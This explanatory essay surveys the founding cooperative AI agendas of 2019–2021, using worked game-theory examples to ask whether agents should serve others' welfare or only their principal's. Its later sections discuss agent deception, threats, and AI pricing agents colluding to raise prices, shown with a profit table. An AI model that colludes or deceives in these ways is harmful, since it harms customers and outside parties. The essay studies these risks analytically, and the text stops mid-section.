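# What the founding cooperative AI agendas of 2019–2021 wanted artificial agents to aim at

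## Two possible aims for an agent that acts among others

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial agents, and the people and organisations that use them, can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. It got its name and its first research programmes between 2019 and 2021. The field exists because software now acts on people's behalf alongside other people and their software. For example, a scheduling assistant has to agree on a time with someone else's assistant, and a self-driving car has to merge into a lane full of other cars. Each such agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and principals rarely want exactly the same things.

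A designer could build a prosocial agent, whose objective includes other people's welfare as well as its principal's. The alternative is a mutual-gains agent, which is loyal to its principal and skilled at finding and securing arrangements that are better for every party. A good commercial negotiator works in the second way. She represents one client, and much of her value to that client comes from finding deals that the other side will also sign.

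Phrases such as "joint welfare" and "mutually beneficial" fit both designs, so it is easy to write about cooperation without choosing between them. The choice still matters, most obviously when the other side takes advantage of the agent.

### The three founding texts

Three texts set the field's research agenda, and their dates overlap. The longest is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). Its title page dates the first draft to August 2019 and the current one to 15 December 2020, which its eight authors prepared for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The other seven (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Larson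 also worked at the University of Waterloo.

The second text, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), came out between those two drafts. It sets out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on reducing risks of astronomical suffering. Jesse Clifton was also affiliated with the Polaris Research Institute. CLR's own page dates the agenda to January 2020, but a version on the web forum LessWrong is slightly older. In the preface to that version, CLR promised the first instalment for December 15, 2019, and its review of 2020 also places publication at the end of 2019. The organisation consolidated the relevant work of the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute under the CLR name in early 2020, so one early summary credits the agenda to the Effective Altruism Foundation.

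The third is a short commentary in the journal *Nature* from May 2021, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, all from the *Open Problems* group, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. According to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a news item from Larson's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science, they called for a science of cooperative AI that prioritizes intelligence able to promote mutually beneficial joint action. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment, described the aim in nearly the same words.

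### Payoffs, equilibria and welfare

All this work borrows its vocabulary from game theory. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is by that player's own standards. When people delegate to machines, there are two sets of payoffs, one for the people (the principals) and one for the machines (the agents). Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) built a formal model around that distinction in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, and their opening example is useful for introducing the other terms.

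Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the same route, congestion reduces this to 3 each on the motorway or 0 each on the beach road. In the original example, the passengers may value the routes differently from the cars, but this version assumes that they agree.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy by each player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does (3 rather than 2 if the other is there, 6 rather than 0 if it is not), so the only equilibrium has both on the motorway, with 3 each. This is a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want to avoid the jam, but each would like the other to be the one who stays off the motorway.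 Dafoe and colleagues place such games between pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, and pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. In games of pure conflict, such as chess, no cooperation is possible.

Suppose one of the two cars moves to the beach road, changing the payoffs from 3 each to 2 for the car on the beach road and 6 for the other. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. This move isn't one, because the car on the beach road loses 1, but it raises the total payoff from 6 to 8. A welfare function combines the parties' payoffs into a single score. The simplest such function is the sum, and by that measure the new arrangement is better.

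If the cars make the journey every day and take turns on the motorway, each gets 4 on average, which is better for both than the jam. The total is 8 whether they take turns or one car always takes the beach road, so an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer turn-taking. A mutual-gains agent leaves the motorway only if its passenger gets something in return, such as a turn tomorrow or a payment of more than 1, which the other passenger could cover from a gain of 3. So the two aims can lead to different choices even when neither party cheats.

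Clifton lists four welfare functions. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs. The other three start from a "disagreement point", the payoffs that the parties expect if they fail to agree. The Nash function multiplies the parties' gains over that point, the egalitarian function takes the smaller of the two gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky function requires gains in proportion to the most each party could have hoped to gain. With the traffic jam as the disagreement point, sending one car permanently to the beach scores −3 on the Nash function (a gain of 3 times a loss of 1) and −1 on the egalitarian one, while turn-taking scores 1 on both. An agent could therefore have a good social objective and still refuse the sacrifice that the sum recommends.

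### Three agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference more clearly. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other player gets −0.5. A standard application is the arms race, in which both sides would be better off disarming but neither wants to disarm alone.

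A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against a defector. Clifton calls the first difference greed and the second fear, and here each is 0.5. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

If software agents play on behalf of two principals, the total payoff is 2 if both agents cooperate, 1 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. An agent that maximises this total always cooperates, because its cooperation adds 1 whatever the other agent does. Against a defector, its principal gets −0.5 and the other principal gets 1.5. By the agent's standard this is better than mutual defection, because the total is 1 rather than 0, but its principal may disagree.

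Such an agent does not have to weigh both principals equally to cooperate unconditionally. It does so whenever it gives the other side's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own principal's, and below a third it defects unconditionally. In this game, a mildly prosocial agent that gives the other side a weight of a quarter therefore behaves exactly like an entirely selfish one.

An agent that simply maximises its own principal's payoff defects. Two such agents get 0 each, even though both can see the better outcome, because neither has reason to trust the other to cooperate. They lack a conditional commitment, which is a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other party does its part. Here the promise is to cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates. The table gives the payoffs, with that of the agent's own principal first in each cell.

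| Agent | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an agent of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| Maximises its principal's payoff | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Holds to a conditional commitment | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The bottom right cell needs some explanation. If each agent's move depends on the other's move, "both cooperate" is consistent with the two promises, but so is "both defect". One solution is to make each promise depend on something that exists before anyone moves. Clifton describes a construction by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in which the players submit programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 1.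 If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played once.

The construction defects against every program with different code, even one that always cooperates, so it gets 1.5 and leaves its harmless partner with −0.5. An agent that cared only about its principal would do the same if it knew the other side would cooperate regardless. The conditional commitment in the table gives up the extra 0.5 from defecting, which a loyal agent has reason to do only if it had to commit beforehand or if it expects partners who will not let themselves be exploited.

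A conditional commitment can also secure cooperation from a partner with no goodwill. Suppose the other agent cares only about its own principal but can read the promise and believes it. It gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the total is 2. Against the same partner, the agent that maximises the sum and cooperates unconditionally gets −0.5 for its principal and a total of only 1. So even an agent that cares only about the total should sometimes make its cooperation conditional. If the partner is either an agent that always defects or a selfish one that responds to the promise, the promise yields a higher expected total than unconditional cooperation whenever the responsive kind is more likely than not.

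### What cooperative behaviour reveals about the aim

Two agents that maximise the sum both cooperate in the game. So do two agents with conditional commitments, and so does a mixed pair. Each principal gets 1 in all three cases, and someone who saw only the moves could not tell which design the agents had.

Clifton's working paper *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (February 2021) analyses a problem of the same kind. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a Responder a share of a pot of money. If the Responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers. A Responder may do so because she dislikes unfair treatment, or because she hopes that a reputation for toughness will bring better offers later. In Clifton's model, she regards any share below 0.4 as unfair and accepts such a share only if it exceeds the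 sum of her dislike of unfairness and the expected value of the reputation. If her dislike is 0.15 and the reputation is worth 0.05, she accepts offers above 0.2. She does the same if the figures are reversed, so no amount of data from these games can separate the two explanations.

The difference starts to matter when both players know that they will never meet again. Reputation is then worthless, so a Responder motivated by fairness accepts anything above 0.15, and one who was protecting her reputation accepts anything above 0.05. A Proposer who began 90 per cent sure of the reputation story is still 90 per cent sure after a thousand observations. He expects about 0.855 from an offer just above 0.05 (he keeps 0.95 and expects acceptance nine times in ten) and about 0.85 from an offer just above 0.15, so he makes the lower offer. If the Responder's real motive was fairness, she rejects it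 and both get nothing. Clifton admits that the example is built to go wrong, but it illustrates how a motive that past behaviour doesn't reveal can still decide what happens in a new situation.

When paired with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs keeps cooperating, while one that has promised to cooperate only with cooperators stops. But this test does not separate prosocial agents in general from mutual-gains agents. An agent that maximises the payoff of whichever principal is worse off cooperates if it foresees cooperation, because that principal then gets 1 rather than −0.5, and defects if it foresees defection, because 0 is better than −0.5. An agent that maximises the Nash product, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, behaves the same way. Both agents give weight to everyone's welfare, yet in this game they act just like the agent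 with the conditional commitment. Observed behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an agent's aim, and one has to look at the objective its designers wrote.

Sourbut and colleagues later formalized this distinction. They separately measure how competently each agent pursues its own objective, how far it shares its principal's preferences (individual alignment), how far the agents share preferences with one another (collective alignment), and how well they work together despite their differences (collective capabilities). They prove that these four measures can vary independently. A prosocial design raises collective alignment by changing what the agents want, while a mutual-gains design raises collective capabilities without changing their preferences.

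In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two agents loyal to their principals have an individual alignment of 1 and a collective alignment of only about 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with the settings from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments. Two agents that maximise the sum agree with each other completely, so their collective alignment is 1, but the individual alignment of each with its own principal drops to about 0.47. This drop does not harm the principals while both sides use such agents, since they get 1 each instead of 0, and it does harm only when the other side has deployed a different kind of agent.

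Neither route is safe on its own. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which the only equilibrium loses almost all the welfare at stake even though every agent serves its principal perfectly, and others in which this happens even though the agents' preferences are nearly identical. If the agents are both perfectly loyal and perfectly capable, no further Pareto improvement is possible for the principals. But the outcome may not maximize the principals' total welfare, because the agents may implicitly weigh the parties differently from an outside judge.

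### Four questions to put to a proposal

Authors use the same vocabulary of cooperation for both designs, so a reader needs more specific questions to tell which one an author means.

1. Whose preferences count? They may be those of one principal, of all the parties to an interaction, or of everyone whom it affects. Two sellers' agents that agree on a high price have cooperated very well from their principals' point of view, and their customers pay for it. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual who pursues goals among others from that of a planner who seeks the welfare of a whole population.

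2. Does the designer change those preferences? To build a prosocial agent, someone has to write other people's payoffs into its objective. A conditional commitment leaves the objective as it was and changes only what the agent can credibly promise. Dafoe and colleagues treat the alignment of an agent with its principal as a largely separate problem from cooperation among principals.

3. How does the author measure success? In one footnote Dafoe and colleagues conceive of cooperation as a mutually beneficial set of actions in a situation where a worse outcome for the parties was also possible. They also mention a weaker test, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which asks only whether the winners could in principle compensate the losers. The car sent permanently to the beach road passes the weaker test and fails the stricter one. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar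 deployment*, looked for outcomes that are fair "by each of the principals' lights", which is a different standard again from the largest total.

4. What does the agent do when the other side does not reciprocate? An agent that maximises the sum in a single Prisoner's Dilemma carries on cooperating at −0.5. But the sum can also appear in a much harder-nosed design. In a framework that Clifton sketches for learning agents, the parties first bargain over a welfare function, then jointly maximise it, and punish any deviation that they detect. The punishment can be as mild as tit-for-tat, which answers a defection with a defection and then forgives, or as severe as driving the other side's payoff as low as possible from then on, which Clifton considers extremely dangerous. The formula for welfare may be identical to that of the unconditional cooperator, but here it is a term of a contract, and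 it binds neither party once the other has broken it.

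## Open Problems in Cooperative AI: skills for agents whose preferences are given

Dafoe and colleagues wanted a technically precise scope for cooperative AI because they worried that the term might otherwise come to cover aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI too. They briefly define the field as AI research aimed at helping individuals, both humans and machines, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". This definition fits both a prosocial agent and a mutual-gains agent. Their section on scope is more informative because it compares the field with AI alignment. Alignment researchers try to make a machine's preferences match what its human user intends them to be. Dafoe and colleagues put this task largely outside cooperative AI, which "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given".

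If preferences are given, the only way to repair a failure of cooperation is to change what the parties know, can tell each other or can promise, or the rules they live under, rather than make them care more about each other. Dafoe and colleagues call these four things understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and spend most of the report on them. An agent that is good at all four and otherwise keeps to its principal's goals is a mutual-gains agent.

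### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues call the problem between one human and a machine "vertical". The human is the principal and has normative priority, so if the two want different things, the human's wishes count. When alignment succeeds, human and machine have purely common interests and nothing to bargain over. When it falls short, researchers turn to methods of control to make the human's preferences prevail. Dafoe and colleagues don't make control a main concern of their field either.

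A "horizontal" problem involves two or more principals whose preferences should all be taken into account. None of them can settle the matter by giving orders, so they have to bargain, judge whether to believe each other and make promises that will hold. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" treats these problems as the core of cooperative AI and considers them relatively neglected in alignment research.

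The first figure in the report shows the two directions together in six panels. The first panel has two people with a cooperation problem, and the second adds a tool that helps them, such as machine translation. In the third, a person has an AI agent underneath, for instance an email assistant that answers many messages as well as a human assistant would. The fourth combines these into two teams, each with a person and an AI. As the machines improve, interaction between the teams moves "down" from the people to the machines, as it would between fully self-driving cars that coordinate on the road. The last two panels show a planner who improves conditions for a whole population, and organisations with complicated internal structures.

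In the fourth panel, each machine has one person above it. Like a negotiator with one client, the machine considers the other person's wishes because they affect how the other team will behave and because no deal is possible without that team's consent. A drawing of a prosocial agent would need a second vertical line, from the machine to the person on the other side.

Such an agent is useful only if there are joint gains to find, and Dafoe and colleagues argue that there nearly always are. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, counting only how each player ranks the four possible outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is rarer still with a third player, because at least two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the third. Yet Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the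 multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers. They concluded that their field was neglecting the games in which agents can cooperate.

### Three games and their remedies

The report introduces the first three capabilities with one small game each. The table gives the payoffs, with Row's first in each cell.

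| Game (first action, second action) | Both take the first action | Only Column takes the second | Only Row takes the second | Both take the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assurance (C, D) | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt (Stag, Hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (Swerve, Straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the one-sided assurance game, Row and Column are researchers choosing between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. The only equilibrium is for both to choose C, which is also the best outcome for both. But suppose Row doesn't know what Column prefers and thinks Column is equally likely to choose either problem. Row then expects 0.45 from C (half of 1 and half of −0.1) and 0.5 from D, and so picks D. Column picks C, so Row ends up with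 0 and Column with 0.5, although each could have had 1. C is the better choice for Row only if Row is at least about 52 per cent sure that Column will choose it. Learning Column's preferences is enough to make Row sure, and that is what Dafoe and colleagues mean by understanding.

Goodwill alone would not have prevented this mistake. Suppose Row maximises the sum of the two payoffs and thinks Column is equally likely to have the preferences above or their mirror image, with D as the favourite. The expected total is then 1.2 if Row chooses C and 1.25 if Row chooses D. Row therefore chooses D, making the same mistake as the self-interested Row, and needs the same information to correct it.

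The example also shows an unusual use of preference learning. In alignment research, a machine usually learns a person's preferences to serve them, but Row needs Column's preferences only to predict what Column will do. Dafoe and colleagues discuss both uses and note that when interests conflict, people may have reason to misrepresent what they want. A counterpart who knows that Row will act on a stated preference can gain by stating a false one.

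In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who knows the payoffs still has to predict what the other hunter will do. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each gets 1 if both hunt the stag, 0 for hunting a hare, and −1.2 for hunting the stag alone, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects −0.1 from the stag and 0 from the hare, and so chooses the hare. The stag is the better choice only if the hunter is more than about 55 per cent confident that the other will hunt it too.

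The remedy here is communication. If Row says "Stag" and Column believes it, Column's best response is to hunt the stag, which makes hunting the stag best for Row too. Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement self-committing. It works even between two entirely self-interested hunters, since neither has anything to gain by lying. If each hunter instead maximised the sum of the payoffs, about 27 per cent confidence that the other would hunt the stag would be enough to make hunting it the better choice, so concern for the other makes it easier to coordinate on the stag. But it doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, because two such hunters will still both go after hares if each firmly expects the other to do so.

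Communication becomes less credible as interests diverge, because each side now has a reason to deceive. Dafoe and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is a costly signal, an action that is too hard to fake, such as earning a good grade in an arduous course to prove one's aptitude. Another is an incentive-compatible mechanism, under which each party does best by telling the truth. A third is cryptography that lets the owner of some data release it for one narrow purpose and keep the rest private, so that researchers can train a medical model on patients' records without seeing them. These remedies make honesty advantageous or safe, so none of them requires a party that values honesty for its own sake.

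In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each most wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash and each gets a payoff of 0. A driver can announce that she is going straight, but the other may pretend not to hear or not to believe her. If she can credibly bind herself to going straight, the other driver's best response is to swerve, and they avoid the crash.

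The benefits of this remedy are less evenly shared than those of the first two. The driver who commits gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5, which is better for both than a crash. But without commitment, the game has another equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time, so they crash one time in four and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. Compared with that equilibrium, commitment raises the total payoff from 1.5 to 2 but lowers the payoff of the driver who gives way from 0.75 to 0.5. If both drivers commit at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

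Chicken is also the only one of the three games that a prosocial motive would solve by itself. The payoffs add up to 2 in every outcome except the crash. An agent that maximises the sum can therefore always swerve without lowering it, and if both agents do this, each gets 1. Dafoe and colleagues don't mention this solution. They leave both drivers wanting to go straight and give one of them a commitment device.

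"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes commitment devices as either "hard" or "soft". A hard device removes options, as when an invading general burns his boats so that his army can't retreat. A soft device leaves the options open but makes some of them less attractive, for example by adding a penalty for breaking a contract. Soft devices change an agent's incentives, which may explain why the paper says it takes *fundamental* preferences as given. Someone who faces a penalty for breach has a new reason to keep her word, but she still cares about the same things as before.

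Commitments can also depend on what others do, like the conditional promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" gives the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as a real-world example. Each participating US state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. No state has to change how it awards its votes until enough others have joined, so none has to act first and trust the rest to follow.

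Improving these skills without changing agents' motives can reduce cooperation, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two self-interested players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Knowing that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument holds only if each player knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. Players who reason less deeply about each other may go on cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly, perhaps because the idea of defecting takes longer to occur to them. Two agents that maximised the sum of their payoffs would prefer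 to cooperate even in the last round, so the backward argument would not apply to them. This advantage of the prosocial design grows as agents get better at modelling one another.

### Institutions change the game from outside

The fourth capability, institutions, belongs to a group more than to any single agent. Dafoe and colleagues use the term broadly, to cover conventions such as driving on one side of the road, norms that people back with informal sanctions, and formal rules and governments. In game theory terms, an institution may help players settle on one of several equilibria. It may also link one game to others or change the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that this "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

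Chicken can illustrate two of these cases. Suppose a traffic light where the drivers meet shows green to one of them at random and red to the other. The driver with the green light expects the other to swerve, so going straight earns her 1.5 and swerving earns 1. The driver with the red light expects the other to go straight, so swerving earns her 0.5 and going straight earns 0. The light changes only what the drivers expect of each other, but each obeys it out of self-interest and averages 1 over many encounters.

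Suppose a fine of 0.6 for driving straight replaces the light. Against a driver who swerves, going straight yields 0.9 and swerving yields 1. Against one who goes straight, going straight yields −0.6 and swerving yields 0.5. Swerving is now better in either case, so both drivers swerve, both get 1, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 0.5 has this effect.

A fine and a prosocial objective both change the numbers that an agent compares. The fine changes what will happen to a driver who goes straight, while the prosocial objective changes how much she minds what happens to the other driver. A fine therefore works only where someone can detect the offence and collect the money. A prosocial objective still guides the agent where there are no police, though it also leaves the agent open to exploitation there.

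Institutions of this kind can start informally. In the report's example of file-sharing networks, users at first refuse to share with people who don't share. Later the network can enforce the rule by slowing service for anyone who doesn't share. A selfish user then shares because it gets her faster downloads. Whoever writes such a rule has to take the planner perspective and consider the whole population of users, but the users don't have to become less selfish.

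### The self-driving car

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate all four capabilities with self-driving cars. They first say who is supposed to gain, which is the drivers "or the principals in whose interests they are driving". They then say repeatedly that the AI "and others" would benefit from some skill. For example, a car and a pedestrian both benefit if the car recognises that the pedestrian is looking at a phone and hasn't noticed it. The car also has to understand a police officer's wave and be able to tell the cars behind it about debris on the road.

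The commitment examples are closer to bargaining. In one, car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and car B would make room if it could be sure that A would keep moving and not stay in B's lane. In the other, a driver is blocking a car park while she waits for a space, and she would let the cars behind her pass if she could be sure that none of them would take it. In both examples, a credible promise is enough for the driver to give way, and she doesn't have to do it out of kindness.

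On institutions, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asks what congestion charge would maximise human welfare. It also asks whether a navigation app could move drivers to a pattern of routes that is better for everyone than the usual one, while keeping it in each driver's interest to take part. The two cars from the earlier example illustrate the second question. Without the app, both take the motorway and each gets 3. Suppose the app charges 2 for using the motorway and pays the money to any car on the beach road. If both cars stay on the motorway, each gets only 1, and either can get 4 by switching to the beach road (2 from the road itself and 2 from the other car's charge). The car still on the motorway then gets 6 − 2 = 4. Neither wants to switch again, and both have reason to sign up, since 4 is more than 3. The cars reach the highest possible total, 8, though neither is trying to maximise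 it.

### A division of labour or advice to designers?

All of this supports reading the report as a proposal for mutual-gains agents. But the sentence about given preferences comes from a passage distinguishing one research field from another, and researchers can leave a question to a neighbouring field without taking a view on the answer. Dafoe and colleagues describe research fields as bets about where productive conversations lie. They call safety and alignment the complement to cooperative AI in achieving broad coordination within society, and they want to add cooperation to a list of research aims that already includes safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness. The scope section contains no warning against prosocial agents.

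A player's payoffs may already reflect concern for other people, so preferences taken as given need not be selfish. An agent that shares its principal's generosity still needs the skills, as the well-meaning researcher in the assurance game did. On this reading, the four capabilities are useful to both selfish and generous agents, and the report doesn't choose between them. The field still presents its relation to alignment in these terms. One learning goal of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?*, the opening section of an introductory course, is to explain why alignment may not be enough to make AI systems safe when several of them interact.

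The case for reading the sentence as advice depends on what happens when both alignment and cooperative AI research succeed. Dafoe and colleagues say that an aligned agent and its principal have purely common interests. An agent that maximises the total payoff is misaligned by this definition unless its passenger also cares about the total, because it is willing to send the passenger to the beach road permanently to raise that total. So if alignment researchers deliver what the report assigns to them, and cooperative AI researchers add the four capabilities, the resulting agent will be loyal to its principal and good at making deals, but prosocial only if the principal wants it to be.

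At least one early reader, Rohin Shah, pictured the agents in this way. Discussing the later *Nature* commentary in his Alignment Newsletter, he imagined an AI system that cooperates with others "presumably on behalf of some human principal", and does so better than the principal would have. "Presumably" suggests that he was inferring something the commentary had left open. Shah also thought that an AI system with better skills for cooperating with humans should be easier to align with its principal, as well as better at cooperating with other people. If he is right, vertical and horizontal work overlap more than the drawing shows.

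*Cooperative AI*, a beginner's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts a later definition of cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". Its author also found this hard at first to distinguish from alignment, understood as reaching goals in a way that is good for everyone, and came to think that the term makes most sense in social dilemmas. That fits the report's emphasis on social dilemmas, for which its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

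On the wording alone, the division of labour is the better interpretation. A theorist can easily accept it, because she can study two firms or two states and take their aims as given. It is harder to maintain for someone who builds agents by reinforcement learning, the method in which Dafoe and colleagues say they are immersed, because she has to decide what to reward before training starts. Dafoe and colleagues ask how best to integrate human norms and ethics "into cooperative arrangements", which leaves open whether any of these norms and ethics belong in the agent's own objective. If the designer turns to alignment research for the answer, as the report's division of labour implies, she learns that the agent should want what its principal intends. She therefore builds the mutual-gains agent by default, even though the scope section doesn't require it.

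## Open Problems in Cooperative AI: where social welfare enters

Several passages in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" suggest instead that agents should aim at everyone's welfare. One is in the section on motivation, where Dafoe and colleagues argue that calling the field "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" would leave out the "pro-social bet motivating the field". Researchers are making this bet, expecting society to gain from their work on cooperation. A chemist may develop a drug for equally public-spirited reasons, but the doctor who prescribes it still treats one patient at a time. The researchers' motivation is therefore weak evidence about what the field's agents should aim at.

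### The individual and the planner

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish two perspectives on a cooperation problem, based on whose welfare most concerns the researcher. A researcher taking the individual perspective tries to achieve one participant's goals, usually by improving its understanding, communication or ability to commit. A researcher taking the planner perspective tries to achieve "some notion of social welfare" for a whole population, usually through policies, institutions and central mechanisms. An individual's agent optimises against the likely responses of others, while a planner studies what state a large population will settle into and what would move it to a better one.

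Social welfare is therefore an explicit aim in the report, but for the planner. Dafoe and colleagues generally associate the individual perspective with machine agents and the planner perspective with human populations, though they allow for exceptions. They list norms, policies, mediators and institutions among the things a planner might influence, but not the agents' own objectives, although setting those would clearly be useful to a planner who could do it. In Chicken, for example, the planner could prevent every crash by making each driver care about the other's payoff as much as their own.

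The two perspectives come closest in a footnote. It quotes former UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, who argued that everyone involved in international relations should "speak for the world" and not from purely national interest. Dafoe and colleagues use this prosocial advice to illustrate a skill. They argue that a highly competent cooperator probably has to be able to think like a planner, because she needs to see which changes would help the whole group, herself included.

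A loyal agent can use that skill for its own side. In the earlier example of the motorway and the beach road, an agent that thinks about the group sees that the cars should take turns on the motorway instead of meeting in a jam, but it can propose unequal turns. If its passenger gets the motorway three days out of four, she averages 5 and the other passenger averages 3, the same as he got in the jam. If she gets it slightly less often, both are better off than in the jam. An agent acting for everyone would have no reason to favour its own passenger.

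### Norms, deception and threats

Dafoe and colleagues also want AI that can learn to recognise and follow human norms, and apply them in new circumstances and with new partners. How far such an agent departs from serving its principal depends on why it follows the norm. On one common interpretation, a norm is an equilibrium, so no one gains by breaking it alone. A loyal agent can follow that kind of norm out of self-interest, as the drivers at the traffic light did. In other work that the report reviews, designers impose norms as constraints before the agents start running, to reduce the need for negotiation and the chance of conflict later. An agent under such a constraint follows the norm even when its principal would gain from breaking it.

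This agent is like a lawyer who fights for one client but may not lie to the court. It gives no weight to the other side's welfare, so it is not prosocial, but it has fewer options than a pure mutual-gains agent.

Dafoe and colleagues consider similar constraints on communication. They expect scientists, policymakers and the public to debate which norms machines should follow, such as declaring that they are machines and committing to avoid deception. Near the end of the report, they ask whether researchers can test how inclined an agent is to coerce others, and "decide how AIs should behave with respect to deception and threats". This question is the best evidence in the report that they wanted more from agents than skill, since it concerns what agents tend to do with their skills. It also leaves the decision about how agents should behave to people other than each agent's principal.

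It is still only a question, and answering it with a ban on lies and threats would not make an agent prosocial, because an agent that never lies or threatens can still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ban might also hinder cooperation. The conditional commitment "I will cooperate only if you do" works because it warns that defection will meet with defection. A sensible rule would have to distinguish this kind of commitment from extortion, in which someone demands payment for not doing harm that they have no other reason to do.

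The later *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explicitly includes prosocial agents among the things that researchers could create. Its short entry on cooperative AI describes agents that help strangers and have an "intrinsic interest in others achieving their goals." The closest Dafoe and colleagues come to this is their question about deception and threats.

### The ambiguity of joint welfare

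The definition of the field depends on "joint welfare", and Dafoe and colleagues consider the problem of improving it "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. But the two standards they mention, Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks, can give different results. Suppose two parties each have 4. A move to 5 each meets both standards. A move that gives the first party 12 and the second party 3 passes only the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which the winners must be able to compensate the losers. The first party could use its gain of 8 to cover the second party's loss of 1, but the test doesn't require it to. A planner who goes by total welfare would welcome the move because it raises the total from 8 to 15, while a faithful agent of the second party would refuse it.

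If the first party can bind itself to pay 2, the result is 10 and 5, and the second party's agent accepts. Skill at making commitments can therefore turn a Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement. But any payment between 1 and 8 makes both parties better off than they were at 4 each, and ranking those results requires a welfare function, which the definition doesn't supply.

A bigger ambiguity is whether the "set of agents" includes outsiders, such as the customers of two sellers who agree on a high price.

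### How cooperation can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues discuss this problem under "exclusion and collusion", one of three downsides they see in their field. Better cooperation benefits those who cooperate, by definition, but it can hurt others. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trade. People work together to transfer wealth from society to themselves without producing anything, and greater cohesion in one country can endanger its rivals. Societies forbid firms to coordinate prices and students to share exam answers because competition encourages effort, reveals private information and helps allocate resources efficiently.

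*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a pricing model that lets us work out the harm in a simple case. Each of two sellers sells less when it raises its own price and more when its rival does. For illustration, suppose each seller's sales are 14, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Each unit costs 2 to make, and each seller charges either 6 or 8.

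| Prices (A, B) | A's profit | B's profit | Change for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 6, 8 | 40 | 24 | −12 |
| 8, 8 | 36 | 36 | −28 |

When both prices go up to 8, customers pay 2 more on each of the 12 units they still buy, which costs them 24. They also lose benefits worth 4 on the 4 units they no longer buy.

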